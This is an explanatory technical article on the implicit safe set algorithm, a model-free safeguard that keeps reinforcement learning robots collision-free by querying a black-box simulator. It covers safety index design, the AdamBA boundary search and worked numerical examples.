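# The implicit safe set algorithm: keeping a reinforcement learning agent safe by querying a black-box simulator

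## Safety at every step, and why it usually needs a model

The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) keeps a robot safe while a reinforcement learning agent learns, by trial and error, to control it. ISSA is a safeguard, a program that sits between the agent and the robot. When the agent proposes an action, the safeguard tries it in a simulator, and if the predicted result fails a safety test, the safeguard sends the robot a nearby action that passes. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) presented the algorithm for mobile robots that must not run into obstacles. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended it to controllers that act at longer intervals. Most other safeguards with comparable guarantees need the robot's equations of motion, which people who train such agents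 often do not have. ISSA needs only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action.

### Average limits and hard limits

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in a series of time steps. At each step it observes the state (for a wheeled robot, this might be its position and velocity and the positions of nearby obstacles), picks an action, such as how hard to accelerate and how sharply to turn, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. At the start, the agent has no information about which actions lead to high reward, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Exploring a computer game takes little more than time, but a robot that explores while sharing a floor with people will cause some collisions.

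The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot hits something, but the robot then has to collide with things to learn to avoid them. Zhao and colleagues call these penalties posterior measures because they act after the collision, and argue that a robot needs prior measures that stop it from entering the unsafe state at all.

A more careful remedy tracks collisions separately from reward. Each step has a cost, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. Constrained policy optimisation and Lagrangian methods both work roughly this way. But the limit applies to an average, so a policy that crashes once in every hundred runs satisfies a limit of 0.01 collisions per run. In theory, a limit of zero solves this, because a cost that is never negative can average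 zero only if it is zero with probability 1. In practice, the agent has to estimate the average from past runs, which may already have included collisions.

A hard constraint applies at every time step, including in the first minutes of training, when the policy is close to random. Control engineers have worked on such constraints for decades, and ISSA takes its main ideas from their work.

### States that are safe now and doomed anyway

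The user of a safeguard first declares which states are acceptable. Together these states form the safe set. For collision avoidance the declaration is short: the robot must keep at least a distance d_min from every obstacle, measured between centres, where d_min covers the radius of the robot plus that of the obstacle. Written as a function of the state x, with d for the distance to an obstacle,

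φ₀(x) = d_min − d,

and the safe set contains every state with φ₀(x) ≤ 0. With several obstacles, φ₀ is the largest of these differences, so one obstacle that is too close is enough to make the state unsafe.

This definition includes some states from which no action can keep the robot safe. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle heading for an obstacle too fast to stop. To illustrate with invented numbers, a car drives straight at a long wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and its front bumper must stay at least 1 metre from the wall. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres. When the bumper is 8 metres from the wall, the state is in the safe set with 7 metres to spare, but even under full braking the car will cross the 1-metre line at about 5.5 metres per second. Full braking from 12 metres away would have stopped it 2 metres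 short of the wall. A car 8 metres away but moving at only 2 metres per second can also stay clear of the line, because it can stop within 0.4 metres.

So a safeguard that checks only whether the robot is in the safe set will detect the danger too late. It has to confine the robot to a smaller set that excludes the doomed states and is forward invariant, so a system that starts in it never leaves. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) calls this requirement persistent feasibility, meaning that the robot must also avoid any future state in which no action is safe. An engineer with the equations of motion can often work out such a set by hand, as with the stopping-distance formula for the car. The paper notes that this becomes difficult when the only description of the robot is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

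### The safe set algorithm

Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published a general method for this problem in 2014, the safe set algorithm, and ISSA builds on it directly. The safe set algorithm measures the danger of a state with one number, the safety index φ. It allows only actions that keep φ from rising above zero or, if φ is already positive, bring it back down.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, Liu (2017) sets three conditions on the index φ. It must change smoothly over time. The robot's action must directly affect φ's rate of change. And if the robot starts in the safe set and makes φ fall whenever φ is at or above zero, it must never reach an unsafe state.

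The second condition rules out the obvious candidate, φ₀ itself. For a car that the agent controls through its accelerator and brake, the distance shrinks at the current speed, which no action can change instantly. Braking reduces the speed gradually, so it affects the distance only later. Adding a term for the closing speed to the index fixes this. A fast approach from 8 metres then has a higher index than a slow one, and braking lowers the index immediately.

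Even with a good index, the safe set algorithm must still choose an action. The learning agent has proposed one, called the nominal action, presumably for its reward. The algorithm therefore picks the permitted action nearest to the nominal one. Mathematicians call this step a projection.

How hard the projection is depends on what the engineer knows. Suppose that the robot's dynamics (the law by which its state changes) are known and control-affine, which means that for any given state the rate of change is a fixed part plus a part linear in the action u:

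ẋ = h(x) + g(x)u.

The dot marks a rate of change over time. By the chain rule the index then changes at the rate

φ̇ = ∇φ·h(x) + ∇φ·g(x)u = p + q·u.

The number p is what the index would do if the action were zero, mostly because of the robot's momentum. The vector q gives the effect of each component of the action. Both are fixed once the state is known. If the index has to fall at a rate of at least η, then the permitted actions are those with

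q·u ≤ −η − p.

This is a single linear inequality. In a plane of possible actions its boundary is a straight line, with all permitted actions on one side, and in higher dimensions the boundary is a flat surface. The permitted actions form a half-space. To find the nearest point of a half-space within the robot's action limits is a quadratic program, a standard problem that solvers handle very quickly. Where the limits do not get in the way, the answer even has a closed form:

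u = u_nominal − [(q·u_nominal + p + η) / ‖q‖²] q.

For example, if p = 3, q = (2, −1), η = 1 and the nominal action is (1, 1), the index would rise at a rate of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 without correction. The bracket equals (1 + 3 + 1)/5 = 1, so the correction subtracts (2, −1) and the robot executes (−1, 2). The index then changes at a rate of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which is the required decrease. In *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (2019), Wei and Liu split the action into a part along q, which alone affects safety, and a part perpendicular to q, which the projection leaves unchanged so the agent can still use it for its task.

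Now suppose that the motors limit each component of the action to between −1 and 1, so the corrected action (−1, 2) is no longer available. The best the robot can do is (−1, 1), which keeps the index constant instead of lowering it, so no permitted action exists at this state. Liu and Tomizuka proved in 2014 that a suitable action always exists if actions are unbounded, but every real motor has limits. Carnegie Mellon University's *nsf career*, a project page of Liu's laboratory, illustrates the problem with four sampled states of one system. With the user's original safety specification as the index, one of the four states had no permitted action, and with a hand-tuned index, another had almost none. An index with parameters found by automated search left permitted actions everywhere.

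Control barrier functions, a better-known close relative of the safe set algorithm, also keep a scalar measure of danger low. The two methods differ mainly in when they correct the nominal action. As Wei and Liu explain, the safe set algorithm leaves the action alone until φ reaches zero and then corrects it sharply, while a barrier function limits how fast φ may rise even when φ is well below zero, so its corrections are more frequent and gentler. In their simulated tests on four kinds of robot, these were the best of the existing methods, and a hybrid of the two did better still on most tests.

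All of this depends on p and q, and hence on the formulas h and g. In a simulation from Liu's dissertation, a two-joint robot arm working next to a person drew back when the person approached quickly and moved away when the person suddenly changed course. To compute q for this arm, Liu needed its Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of the point on the arm nearest to the person. This calculation is short for two joints, but it can be a research project for a legged robot with contacts, friction and imperfect motors.

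Judging by the survey in Zhao and colleagues' journal paper, earlier safeguards for learning agents similarly depended on a model of the system. Cheng and colleagues combined barrier functions with reinforcement learning in 2019, but their method relies on control-affine dynamics. ShieldNN, a neural network that filters unsafe actions, is specific to one simplified model of a car. A 2018 framework by Fisac and colleagues works with any learning algorithm but requires explicit equations for the system's dynamics.

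### When the dynamics are a black box

People who train robots by reinforcement learning usually have a simulator, and sometimes a neural network trained on data to predict the robot's motion. Either can serve as black-box dynamics, a function f that takes a state x and an action u and returns the next state f(x, u) without revealing its formula. "Model-free" in the title of the 2021 paper means that the algorithm doesn't need this formula, though it still uses a model to predict the next state. Each evaluation of f for a candidate action is called a query.

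Simulators and digital controllers move in time steps, so ISSA states its requirement for the next step instead of for a rate of change. An action u meets the decrease condition in state x if

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

Here η ≥ 0 is the required decrease per step. With η = 0.1, a robot at φ = 0.5 must lower the index to 0.4 or less in the next step, and a robot at φ = 0.05 must lower it to zero or less. At φ = −2, the robot may take any action that keeps the index at or below zero, so the condition hardly restricts the agent when it is far from obstacles. The actions that meet the condition in a given state make up the safe action set.

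If every state offers such an action and f predicts correctly, forward invariance follows almost at once. When φ is at or below zero, the condition keeps it there at the next step and at every step after that. The guarantee covers states that are in the safe set and also have φ ≤ 0. The second condition is not enough by itself, because a robot that is too close to an obstacle but retreating fast can have a negative index. When time steps are very short, a robot that starts out meeting both conditions cannot get too close, because at exactly d_min, φ ≤ 0 means that it is not closing in. If a robot starts with φ above zero, a positive η also guarantees that it enters the safe region after finitely many steps, a property called finite-time return. From φ = 0.5 with η = 0.1, the index reaches zero in at most five steps.

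At each step, the safeguard must then find the action u that minimises ‖u − u_nominal‖² among those that meet the decrease condition. This is the same projection as before, and the safe action set still exists, but without the equations nobody can write it down. A query shows whether one particular action is in the set, but it doesn't give a vector q that would let us check all the others. The set also need not be a half-space. For example, a robot facing a pillar may be safe if it swerves hard to the left or right but unsafe for everything in between, which splits the safe set into two separate pieces.

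One workaround is to treat the set of safe actions as a half-space. Dalal and colleagues did roughly this in 2018, with a safety layer that learns a linear model from recorded data and then corrects actions with a closed formula. Zhao and colleagues object that a linear model is wrong for most systems, and that the half-space assumption overlooks states where no safe action may exist. Testing every action on a grid is practical only in small cases. The simulated four-legged robot in the 2021 experiments by Zhao and colleagues has actions with 12 components, so a grid with ten values for each would require a trillion queries at every time step.

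ISSA has two stages. In the offline stage, before the robot moves, the designer uses a few physical limits, such as top speed and maximum braking, to choose safety index parameters that give every state at least one safe action. This stage deals with the bounded motors that the 2014 result left out. In the online stage, which replaces the quadratic program, the safeguard queries the black box to check whether the nominal action meets the decrease condition, and lets it through if it does. If it does not, a line search looks for the edge of the safe action set, where the safe action nearest the nominal one must lie.

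### Publication history

Zhao, He and Liu presented the algorithm at the Conference on Robot Learning in London in November 2021. The proceedings are dated 2022, so some reference lists cite the paper as Zhao, He and Liu (2022). The abstract on the proceedings website lists both forward invariance and finite-time convergence to the safe set, but the abstract and main theorem in the paper itself cover only forward invariance.

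That theorem assumes time steps so short that the robot moves almost continuously. Real controllers have a noticeable interval between actions, during which a robot can enter a dangerous state before the safeguard responds. An extended preprint, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also covers discrete time steps and adds the guarantee of finite-time return. The new guarantee relies on an extra component, the convergence trigger (CTrigger), which stops the robot from circling an obstacle without getting any safer. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the journal version under the same title in December 2025, with Feihan Li as an additional author.

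## Designing the index so that a safe action exists

ISSA's offline stage must produce an index that leaves at least one safe action in every state. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2022) calls the lack of such an action "saturation" and treats choosing the index's parameters under bounded actions as a separate mathematical problem. A suitable index confines the robot to a smaller, forward-invariant region. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) calls such a region an "inner safe set".

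For a robot driving on a flat floor among round obstacles, Zhao and colleagues obtain such a region from one inequality that relates the robot's physical limits to the parameters of the index.

### The index as a speed limit

For an obstacle i at distance d_i, the index is

φ_i = σ + d_min^n − d_i^n − kḋ_i,

and the index φ of the whole state is the largest of the φ_i. The term ḋ_i is the rate at which the distance changes. It is negative when the robot closes in, so an approach raises the index. The designer chooses the positive numbers σ, n and k.

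The formula is easier to read after a rearrangement. The index φ_i is at or below zero exactly when the robot's closing speed, −ḋ_i, is no more than

(d_i^n − d_min^n − σ) / k.

The index limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, and the limit falls as the robot gets nearer. With n = 1, k = 0.5, d_min = 0.15 metres and σ = 0.04, the robot may approach at up to 1.62 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and at up to 0.62 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. At 0.19 metres the limit is zero. Any nearer, the limit is negative and the robot has to back away.

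The parameter σ is therefore a safety margin on top of d_min. An example command in TairanHe's *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA)*, the public code for the 2021 paper, uses the same σ of 0.04, with n = 1 and k = 1. The parameter k sets the weight of the closing speed, so a larger k requires more distance at the same speed.

The exponent n changes how the speed limit varies with distance. It does not change which positions are acceptable, because d_min^n − d^n has the same sign as d_min − d. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the effect of a larger n as strict when close and permissive when far. For example, raising n from 1 to 4 with the other values fixed lowers the limit at 0.5 metres from 0.62 to about 0.04 metres per second, and raises the limit at 1.5 metres from 2.6 to 10 metres per second.

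### What the design rule assumes

The rule uses four quantities, all measured relative to one obstacle. The relative speed is v, and the relative acceleration is a, which is negative under braking. The angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction to the obstacle is α, so α = 0 means a head-on approach. The rate at which α changes is w, which differs from the robot's turning rate because α also changes when the robot drives straight past an obstacle.

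Zhao and colleagues assume that v never exceeds some v_max, and that a and w each stay within limits that include zero. They also assume that for every pair of a and w within these limits, the robot has an action that produces it. The designer can therefore reason about accelerations and turns instead of motor commands, so the rule works without the robot's equations.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls these assumptions easy to meet and says that most wheeled or tracked robots with independently driven wheels satisfy them without needing to move sideways. In the paper's simulated robot, a low-level controller delivers any acceleration up to 2.5 metres per second squared and any turning rate up to 4 radians per second within 6 milliseconds.

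The assumptions are harder to meet when obstacles move. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, v_max has to include the person's speed. If the robot stops, the gap still shrinks at 1.5 metres per second, so the robot must be able to reverse just as fast. If the person speeds up, the robot can't control part of the relative acceleration.

The design rule also assumes that time steps are negligibly short, so that the change in the index over one step is its rate of change times the length of the step. It further relies on the sparse-obstacle assumption, under which at most one obstacle is safety-critical (has φ_i at or above zero) at any moment.

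### Why a head-on approach is the worst case

Suppose for now that there is only one obstacle. The distance changes at the rate ḋ = −v cos α, and a second differentiation gives

d̈ = −a cos α + v w sin α.

The index then changes at the rate

φ̇ = −n d^(n−1) ḋ − k d̈ = n d^(n−1) v cos α + k a cos α − k v w sin α.

The rule sets the required decrease η to zero. If the index φ is below zero, every action passes the test, because φ cannot jump above zero in a vanishingly short step. If φ is zero or higher, the robot needs an action with φ̇ ≤ 0.

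A robot with v = 0 can choose a = 0, and the index stays where it is. A robot that is moving away from the obstacle, or straight past it, has cos α ≤ 0. It can choose a = w = 0, which leaves only the term n d^(n−1) v cos α, and this is zero or negative. So only an approaching robot can run out of safe actions. For an approaching robot cos α is positive, and dividing by k v cos α turns the condition into

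−a/v + w tan α ≥ n d^(n−1) / k.

The robot makes the left-hand side largest by braking as hard as it can, with a = a_min, and turning in the direction that makes w tan α positive. The designer needs to find the state where even this largest value is smallest. Turning contributes nothing when α = 0, and −a_min/v is smallest at top speed, so the worst case is a robot driving straight at the obstacle as fast as it can.

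The right-hand side points to the same state. For n above 1 it grows with d, so the designer needs the largest distance at which φ can still be at or above zero. Substituting ḋ = −v cos α into the index gives

d^n ≤ σ + d_min^n + k v cos α,

and this upper bound is also highest when α = 0 and v = v_max. (The published proof has a minus sign in front of k v cos α where it first states this condition, but its later lines correctly use a plus.) Inserting the worst values on both sides gives the design rule:

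n(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max.

The worst case is the largest distance because the speed limit drops most steeply there. For each metre the robot advances, the limit drops by n d^(n−1)/k, which increases with d when n is above 1. At top speed, the robot covers v_max metres per second, so the limit drops by v_max times that amount each second. The rule ensures that the limit never drops faster than the brakes can slow the robot.

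This result is the core of the paper's Proposition 1, which states that an index chosen by the rule leaves a safe action in every state. Turning isn't necessary for the proof, because full braking with w = 0 meets the condition in every approach. Turning only gives the learning agent more actions to choose from.

### The simplest case, n = 1

With n = 1 the exponent (n−1)/n is zero, so σ and d_min drop out and the rule becomes

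k ≥ v_max / |a_min|.

The right-hand side is the time the robot needs to brake from top speed to a standstill. If a robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, k must be at least 0.4 seconds.

When this robot drives straight at an obstacle at top speed, the index changes at a rate of 1 + ka, where a is the robot's acceleration. With k = 0.5, any acceleration between −2.5 and −2 keeps the index from rising. With k = 0.4, only full braking, at −2.5, keeps it from rising. With k = 0.3, the index rises at 0.25 metres per second even under full braking, so the robot has no safe action.

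The robot with k = 0.3 would not hit anything. At top speed, the index reaches zero when the robot is kv = 0.3 metres from the point where it has to have stopped. Its stopping distance is v²/2|a_min| = 0.2 metres, so it could stop with 0.1 metres to spare. The rule requires a larger k because the proof relies on the index never rising above zero, even for a moment. With k = 0.4, the clearance at top speed is 0.4 metres, twice the stopping distance.

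The robot needs extra clearance because the speed limit makes it brake more gently as it slows. A robot that follows the limit exactly decelerates at v/k. With k = 0.5, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared when moving at 1 metre per second, but at only 1 metre per second squared when moving at half that speed. Its speed decays exponentially, and it approaches the line without crossing it. If it instead waited and then braked fully until it stopped, it would need only the stopping distance.

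### What a larger exponent costs

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to choose n first, according to how strict they want the index to be at short range, and then to raise k until the rule holds. Some k always works, because the left-hand side of the rule falls towards zero as k grows. But a higher k takes away the freedom at long range that a larger n was supposed to provide. For the same illustrative robot, with σ = 0.04 and d_min = 0.15, the rule gives these values:

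| n | Smallest k | Distance at which φ reaches zero, head-on at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.59 m |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.87 m |
| 4 | 6.7 | 1.61 m |

The units of k depend on n, so only the distances are comparable. If σ and d_min are small, the distance in the last column is about n·v_max²/|a_min|, or 2n times the stopping distance. The distance grows with n because the rule allows the speed limit to drop by at most |a_min|/v_max per metre. With n = 1 the limit can drop at this rate everywhere, but with a larger n it does so only at the far end and is needlessly strict nearer the obstacle. So among exponents of 1 or more, n = 1 restricts the agent least. The paper's main benchmark experiments also use n = 1.

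### Tests of the index

Zhao and colleagues also looked at safe action sets directly in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They picked one unsafe state at random and computed how each possible action of a simple two-motor robot would change the index in the next step. They plotted the results as heat maps, with driving on one axis and turning on the other. Red marks actions that would raise the index, and blue marks the ones that would lower it.

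The first index contained only the distance, σ + d_min − d. The map was red throughout, so this index left no safe action, because braking takes time to affect the distance. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) faults an index without a derivative term for the same reason. The robot in the sampled state was presumably moving towards the obstacle. If it had been moving away, the map would probably have been blue throughout, which would have been just as useless for choosing an action.

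The authors then used the full index with n = 2 and set k to 0.25, 0.75, 2 and 5. The blue area grew with k. This agrees with the formula, because the braking an approaching robot needs is proportional to 1/k.

The maps illustrate the rule but are weak evidence for it, because they cover a single state and the rule is a claim about every state, which rests on the proof. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows how an index can fail in other states. In a simple collision-avoidance task, it compared the states that an index marks as safe with a numerical calculation of the states from which the robot can still avoid the obstacle. The paper's learning method starts from an empirical index, which marked some states as safe even though a collision was already inevitable. The learned index did not.

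In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained agents with different values of k on a task in which the robot drives to a series of goals among four circular hazards. The average reward fell as k rose. A larger k leaves the agent more safe actions when the safeguard is active, as the heat maps show, but it also makes the safeguard activate much earlier and therefore far more often. With n = 1 and a closing speed of 1 metre per second, the safeguard activates half a metre from the margin around the obstacle when k = 0.5, and 2 metres from it when k = 2.

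### Is the smallest k the best one?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the optimal k is the smallest one that leaves a safe action in every state, and that the design rule gives the condition for finding it. This choice is good for reward but leaves no safety margin. In the worst case, the illustrative robot with k = 0.4 has to brake at exactly 2.5 metres per second squared. It can still turn freely, since turning has no immediate effect head-on, but its safe actions form a line with no width, and a search that samples actions would almost certainly miss it. If worn brakes deliver only 2.4, the robot has no safe action left.

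A slightly larger k adds a safety margin. With k = 0.5, the robot starts to slow down only 0.1 metres earlier at top speed, and the rule still holds if its braking weakens to 2 metres per second squared or if its top speed turns out to be 1.25 metres per second. A designer could get the same effect by putting pessimistic values of v_max and a_min into the rule.

The published settings for the benchmark experiments in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* do not include the robot's top speed, so readers cannot check whether the values of k meet the rule. The experiments used k = 0.375 where d_min was 0.05 and k = 0.5 where d_min was 0.15, with n = 1 in both cases. For n = 1 the rule does not depend on d_min, so it gives no reason for two different values of k. If the robot brakes as hard as it accelerates, at 2.5 metres per second squared, then k = 0.375 meets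 the rule up to a top speed of about 0.94 metres per second, and k = 0.5 up to 1.25.

### Two critical obstacles at once

The last step of the proof of Proposition 1 extends the result from one obstacle to many. The robot needs a single action that is safe with respect to all of them. If only one obstacle is critical, the others have negative indices and cannot become critical within a vanishingly short step, so any action that is safe with respect to the critical obstacle is safe overall. If two obstacles are critical, each has its own set of safe actions, but the two sets may have no action in common.

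Suppose a robot is standing in a narrow corridor while two carts roll towards it, one from the front and one from behind, each at 0.5 metres per second. With n = 1 and k = 0.5, the robot has to accelerate backwards at 1 metre per second squared or more to keep the front cart's index from rising. The rear cart requires the same acceleration forwards. Because φ is the maximum of the two indices, only the cart with the higher index counts, and the robot can move away from it. This brings the robot closer to the other cart. Once the two indices are equal and positive, no safe action is left, because the robot can't accelerate both ways at once and turning on the spot doesn't change either distance.

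A larger k makes such conflicts more likely, because each obstacle becomes critical sooner. With k = 0.5, each cart becomes critical when it is 0.25 metres from the robot's safety margin, and with k = 2, when it is 1 metre away. This is another reason to keep k small, and it limits how much extra braking margin a designer can gain by raising k in a crowded space.

Stationary obstacles are much less of a problem, at least for n = 1 and very short time steps. If the robot keeps driving straight ahead and brakes at the rate v/k, which the design rule guarantees it can do, each obstacle's index changes at the rate −k v² sin²α/d, where α and d are that obstacle's angle and distance. This rate is never positive, so the same action is safe for every obstacle, however many are critical. The hazards and pillars in the paper's Safety Gym tasks do not move, so even the tasks with four of them do not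 test the case where the sparse-obstacle assumption matters most.

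## How the algorithm searches for a safe action

A well-designed safety index guarantees that every state has at least one safe action, but it does not show where the safe actions are. ISSA has to find one within a single time step by querying the black-box simulator. Ideally, it finds the action closest to the nominal one among those that meet the decrease condition.

The safeguard returns the simulator to the current state before trying each new candidate. The search labels a candidate safe if it meets the decrease condition and unsafe otherwise, regardless of the margin.

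### The nearest safe action lies on the edge

If the nominal action is unsafe, the nearest safe action, u*, lies on the edge of the safe action set. Every action on the straight line between the two is closer to the nominal action than u* is, so it must be unsafe. There are therefore unsafe actions arbitrarily close to u*.

The argument holds only if the robot can execute the actions on this line. It can if the only limits are an upper and a lower bound on each component of the action. The safe action set can have any shape, including several separate pieces.

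The search can therefore ignore the interior of the safe action set. If an action has one component, the edge of the set is a few points. With two components it is usually a curve, and with 12 it is an 11-dimensional surface, which is far too large to map in one time step. AdamBA (Adaptive Momentum Boundary Approximation) instead finds individual points on the edge by searching along straight lines.

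### AdamBA: double the step, then halve the gap

AdamBA starts by drawing several random directions in the space of actions. Each comes from a Gaussian distribution and is scaled to length 1. The papers on ISSA call these directions "gradient vectors", but the algorithm computes no gradients. The designer chooses the number of directions and the distribution's covariance. With equal variances and no correlations, every direction is equally likely. A larger variance for one component, such as braking, makes the search favour changes in that component.

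Each direction defines a ray that starts at the nominal action. AdamBA takes a first step of length β along the ray and queries the action it reaches. As long as the actions it reaches are unsafe, it makes each step twice as long as the previous one, so after m steps it is (2^m − 1)β away from the nominal action. The papers call this stage exponential outreach. If a step goes beyond the robot's action limits, AdamBA discards the ray. If a step lands on a safe action, the stage ends, because there must be an edge between that action and the last unsafe one.

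AdamBA then narrows this bracket by bisection. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half with one safe end and one unsafe end, and repeats until the bracket is shorter than a tolerance ε. It then returns the safe end, which a query has already confirmed is safe. The midpoint might be nearer to the edge, but it could be unsafe.

Lemma 4 of *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that once bisection begins, AdamBA always returns an action with the desired label that is less than ε from the edge. The proof is that the two ends of the bracket always have different labels, so the bracket always contains an edge point, and every point in the bracket is within the bracket's length of that edge point.

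### A worked search

In this example, a robot's action is a single number between −10 and 10. In the current state, the actions at or below −2 are safe, but the safeguard doesn't have this information. The nominal action is 6, the first step is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1.

With only one component, AdamBA can search in two directions, up and down. It tests 6.5, 7.5 and 9.5 along the upward ray, and all three are unsafe. The next step would reach 13.5, which is outside the limits, so AdamBA discards the ray.

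The downward ray tests 5.5, 4.5, 2.5 and −1.5, all unsafe, and then −9.5, which is safe. The edge must therefore lie between −9.5 and −1.5. Bisection narrows this bracket of length 8 as follows:

| Action tested | Label | Remaining bracket | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | safe | −5.5 to −1.5 | 4 |
| −3.5 | safe | −3.5 to −1.5 | 2 |
| −2.5 | safe | −2.5 to −1.5 | 1 |
| −2 | safe | −2 to −1.5 | 0.5 |
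| −1.75 | unsafe | −2 to −1.75 | 0.25 |
| −1.875 | unsafe | −2 to −1.875 | 0.125 |
| −1.9375 | unsafe | −2 to −1.9375 | 0.0625 |

After seven bisections the bracket is shorter than 0.1, and AdamBA returns −2. This value is exactly on the edge only because the example uses round numbers. The downward ray took 12 queries, five for the outreach and seven for the bisection. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 would have 201 points.

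The search saves far more simulator queries when the action has many components. The number of queries along a ray grows only with the logarithm of the ray's length divided by β or ε, regardless of the number of components, while the size of a grid grows exponentially with that number.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a first step, β, of 5 to 10 per cent of the "state-space scale", which presumably means the width of the action space, since β is a change in the action. It also suggests matching ε to the resolution of the motors, because a robot cannot use a finer distinction. In the example, 5 to 10 per cent would be a first step of 1 or 2, which would save one or two queries. Even a first step of 0.01 would bring the total to only 16, so the number of queries is not very sensitive to β. However, a large β could make the search step over a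 narrow range of safe actions.

### Phase one: pick the nearest candidate

ISSA first runs AdamBA from the nominal action along all the random directions. Each successful search yields one safe action, and ISSA returns the one closest to the nominal action.

This procedure also works when the safe action set is in two pieces, as for the robot facing a pillar. Suppose its steering action runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and only actions at or below −0.6 or at or above 0.6 are safe. If the nominal action is 0.1 and the first step is 0.1, the leftward ray reaches the safe set at −0.6 and the rightward ray reaches it at 0.6. These points are 0.7 and 0.5 away from the nominal action, so the robot swerves right.

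Phase one can also fail to find a safe action, because all the random directions may point away from the safe actions. If an action has two components, the safe actions fill a half-plane, and the limits are far away, then each ray has an even chance of pointing towards the edge of the half-plane. The chance that every ray misses is then 1 in 8 with three rays and about 1 in 1,000 with ten.

A ray that points toward safe actions may also fail because it leaves the action space before the search tests one of them. In the worked search, the downward ray succeeded at −9.5, just inside the lower limit of −10. If the limits had been −9 and 9, AdamBA would have discarded the ray, even though every action from −9 to −2 was safe. One extra query at the limit would have prevented this, but the published procedure does not include it.

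The third problem is that the search can step over a narrow safe region. Suppose only the actions from −4 to −2 are safe in the original example. The downward ray tests 5.5, 4.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −9.5, as before, but all five are unsafe because the last step jumps over the safe region. The next step would leave the action space, so this ray fails as well.

### Phase two: start from a known safe action

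If phase one finds no safe action, ISSA tests a grid of actions that covers the whole action space. If none of them is safe, it tries finer grids until it finds a safe action, called the anchor action. This works whenever the safe actions fill a region of some width, because a fine enough grid then has a point inside it.

The anchor action may be far from the nominal action, so instead of sending it to the robot at once, ISSA runs AdamBA again along the line that connects the two. It first searches from the nominal action towards the anchor, with an initial step of a quarter of the distance between them. If this search fails, ISSA searches from the anchor towards the nominal action with the same initial step size.

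In the example with the narrow band, suppose the grid supplies −3 as the anchor. The nominal action is 6, so the distance is 9 and the first step is 2.25. The search from 6 tests 3.75, −0.75 and −9.75. All three are unsafe, and the next step would leave the action space, so the search has again skipped the band. ISSA now searches back from −3, and its first step reaches −0.75. Since −3 is safe and −0.75 is unsafe, the edge must lie between them. Five bisections shorten this bracket from 2.25 to about 0.07, and ISSA returns its safe end, roughly −2.02.

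If the search from the nominal action fails, the search back from the anchor always succeeds. The first step covers a quarter of the distance to the anchor and the second is twice as long, so the search from the nominal action always tests the points one quarter and three quarters of the way there. If this search fails, the point at three quarters must be unsafe. That point is also a quarter of the way back from the anchor, where the search in the other direction takes its first step. The label therefore flips on that step, and bisection begins. This is the proof of Lemma 5, which states that phase two always returns a safe action on the edge once it has an anchor.

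ISSA could get the same guarantee more simply by bisecting between the nominal action and the anchor. The nominal action is unsafe and the anchor is safe, so an edge of a safe region must lie between them. In the example, this would take seven queries instead of the nine used by the two searches. The advantage of searching from the nominal action is that, if the line crosses several safe regions, the sample at one quarter may find one closer to the nominal action than the anchor's.

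Most of the computation in phase two comes from testing the grid points. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that phase two may be too slow for real-time control and that delayed actions could make the robot move jerkily. It suggests testing the points in parallel.

### A safe action nearby, but not always the nearest

ISSA finds an edge point on each successful ray, but the nearest safe action usually lies between the rays. Suppose the action in the original example has a second component, also limited to between −10 and 10. The nominal action is (6, 0), and an action is safe if its first component is at or below −2. The nearest safe action is (−2, 0), at a distance of 8. A ray in the direction (−0.8, 0.6) meets the edge at (−2, 6), at a distance of 10. If this is the only successful ray, ISSA returns (−2, 6), although every other action on the line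 from (−2, 6) to (−2, 0) is safe and closer to the nominal action.

More generally, if the edge is straight and D is the shortest distance to it, a ray at an angle θ to the shortest route meets the edge at a distance of D/cos θ. At 30 degrees the distance is about 15 per cent longer than D, and at 60 degrees it is twice D. With ten random directions in two dimensions, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one is within 30 degrees of the shortest route. With three, the chance is 42 per cent.

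Random directions work less well when actions have many components, because most directions are then nearly perpendicular to the shortest route to a safe action. If θ is the angle between a random direction and that route, the root-mean-square value of cos θ in 12 dimensions is 1/√12, or about 0.29. A ray with that cosine has to travel about 3.5 times the shortest distance and may reach the action limits before it reaches a safe action.

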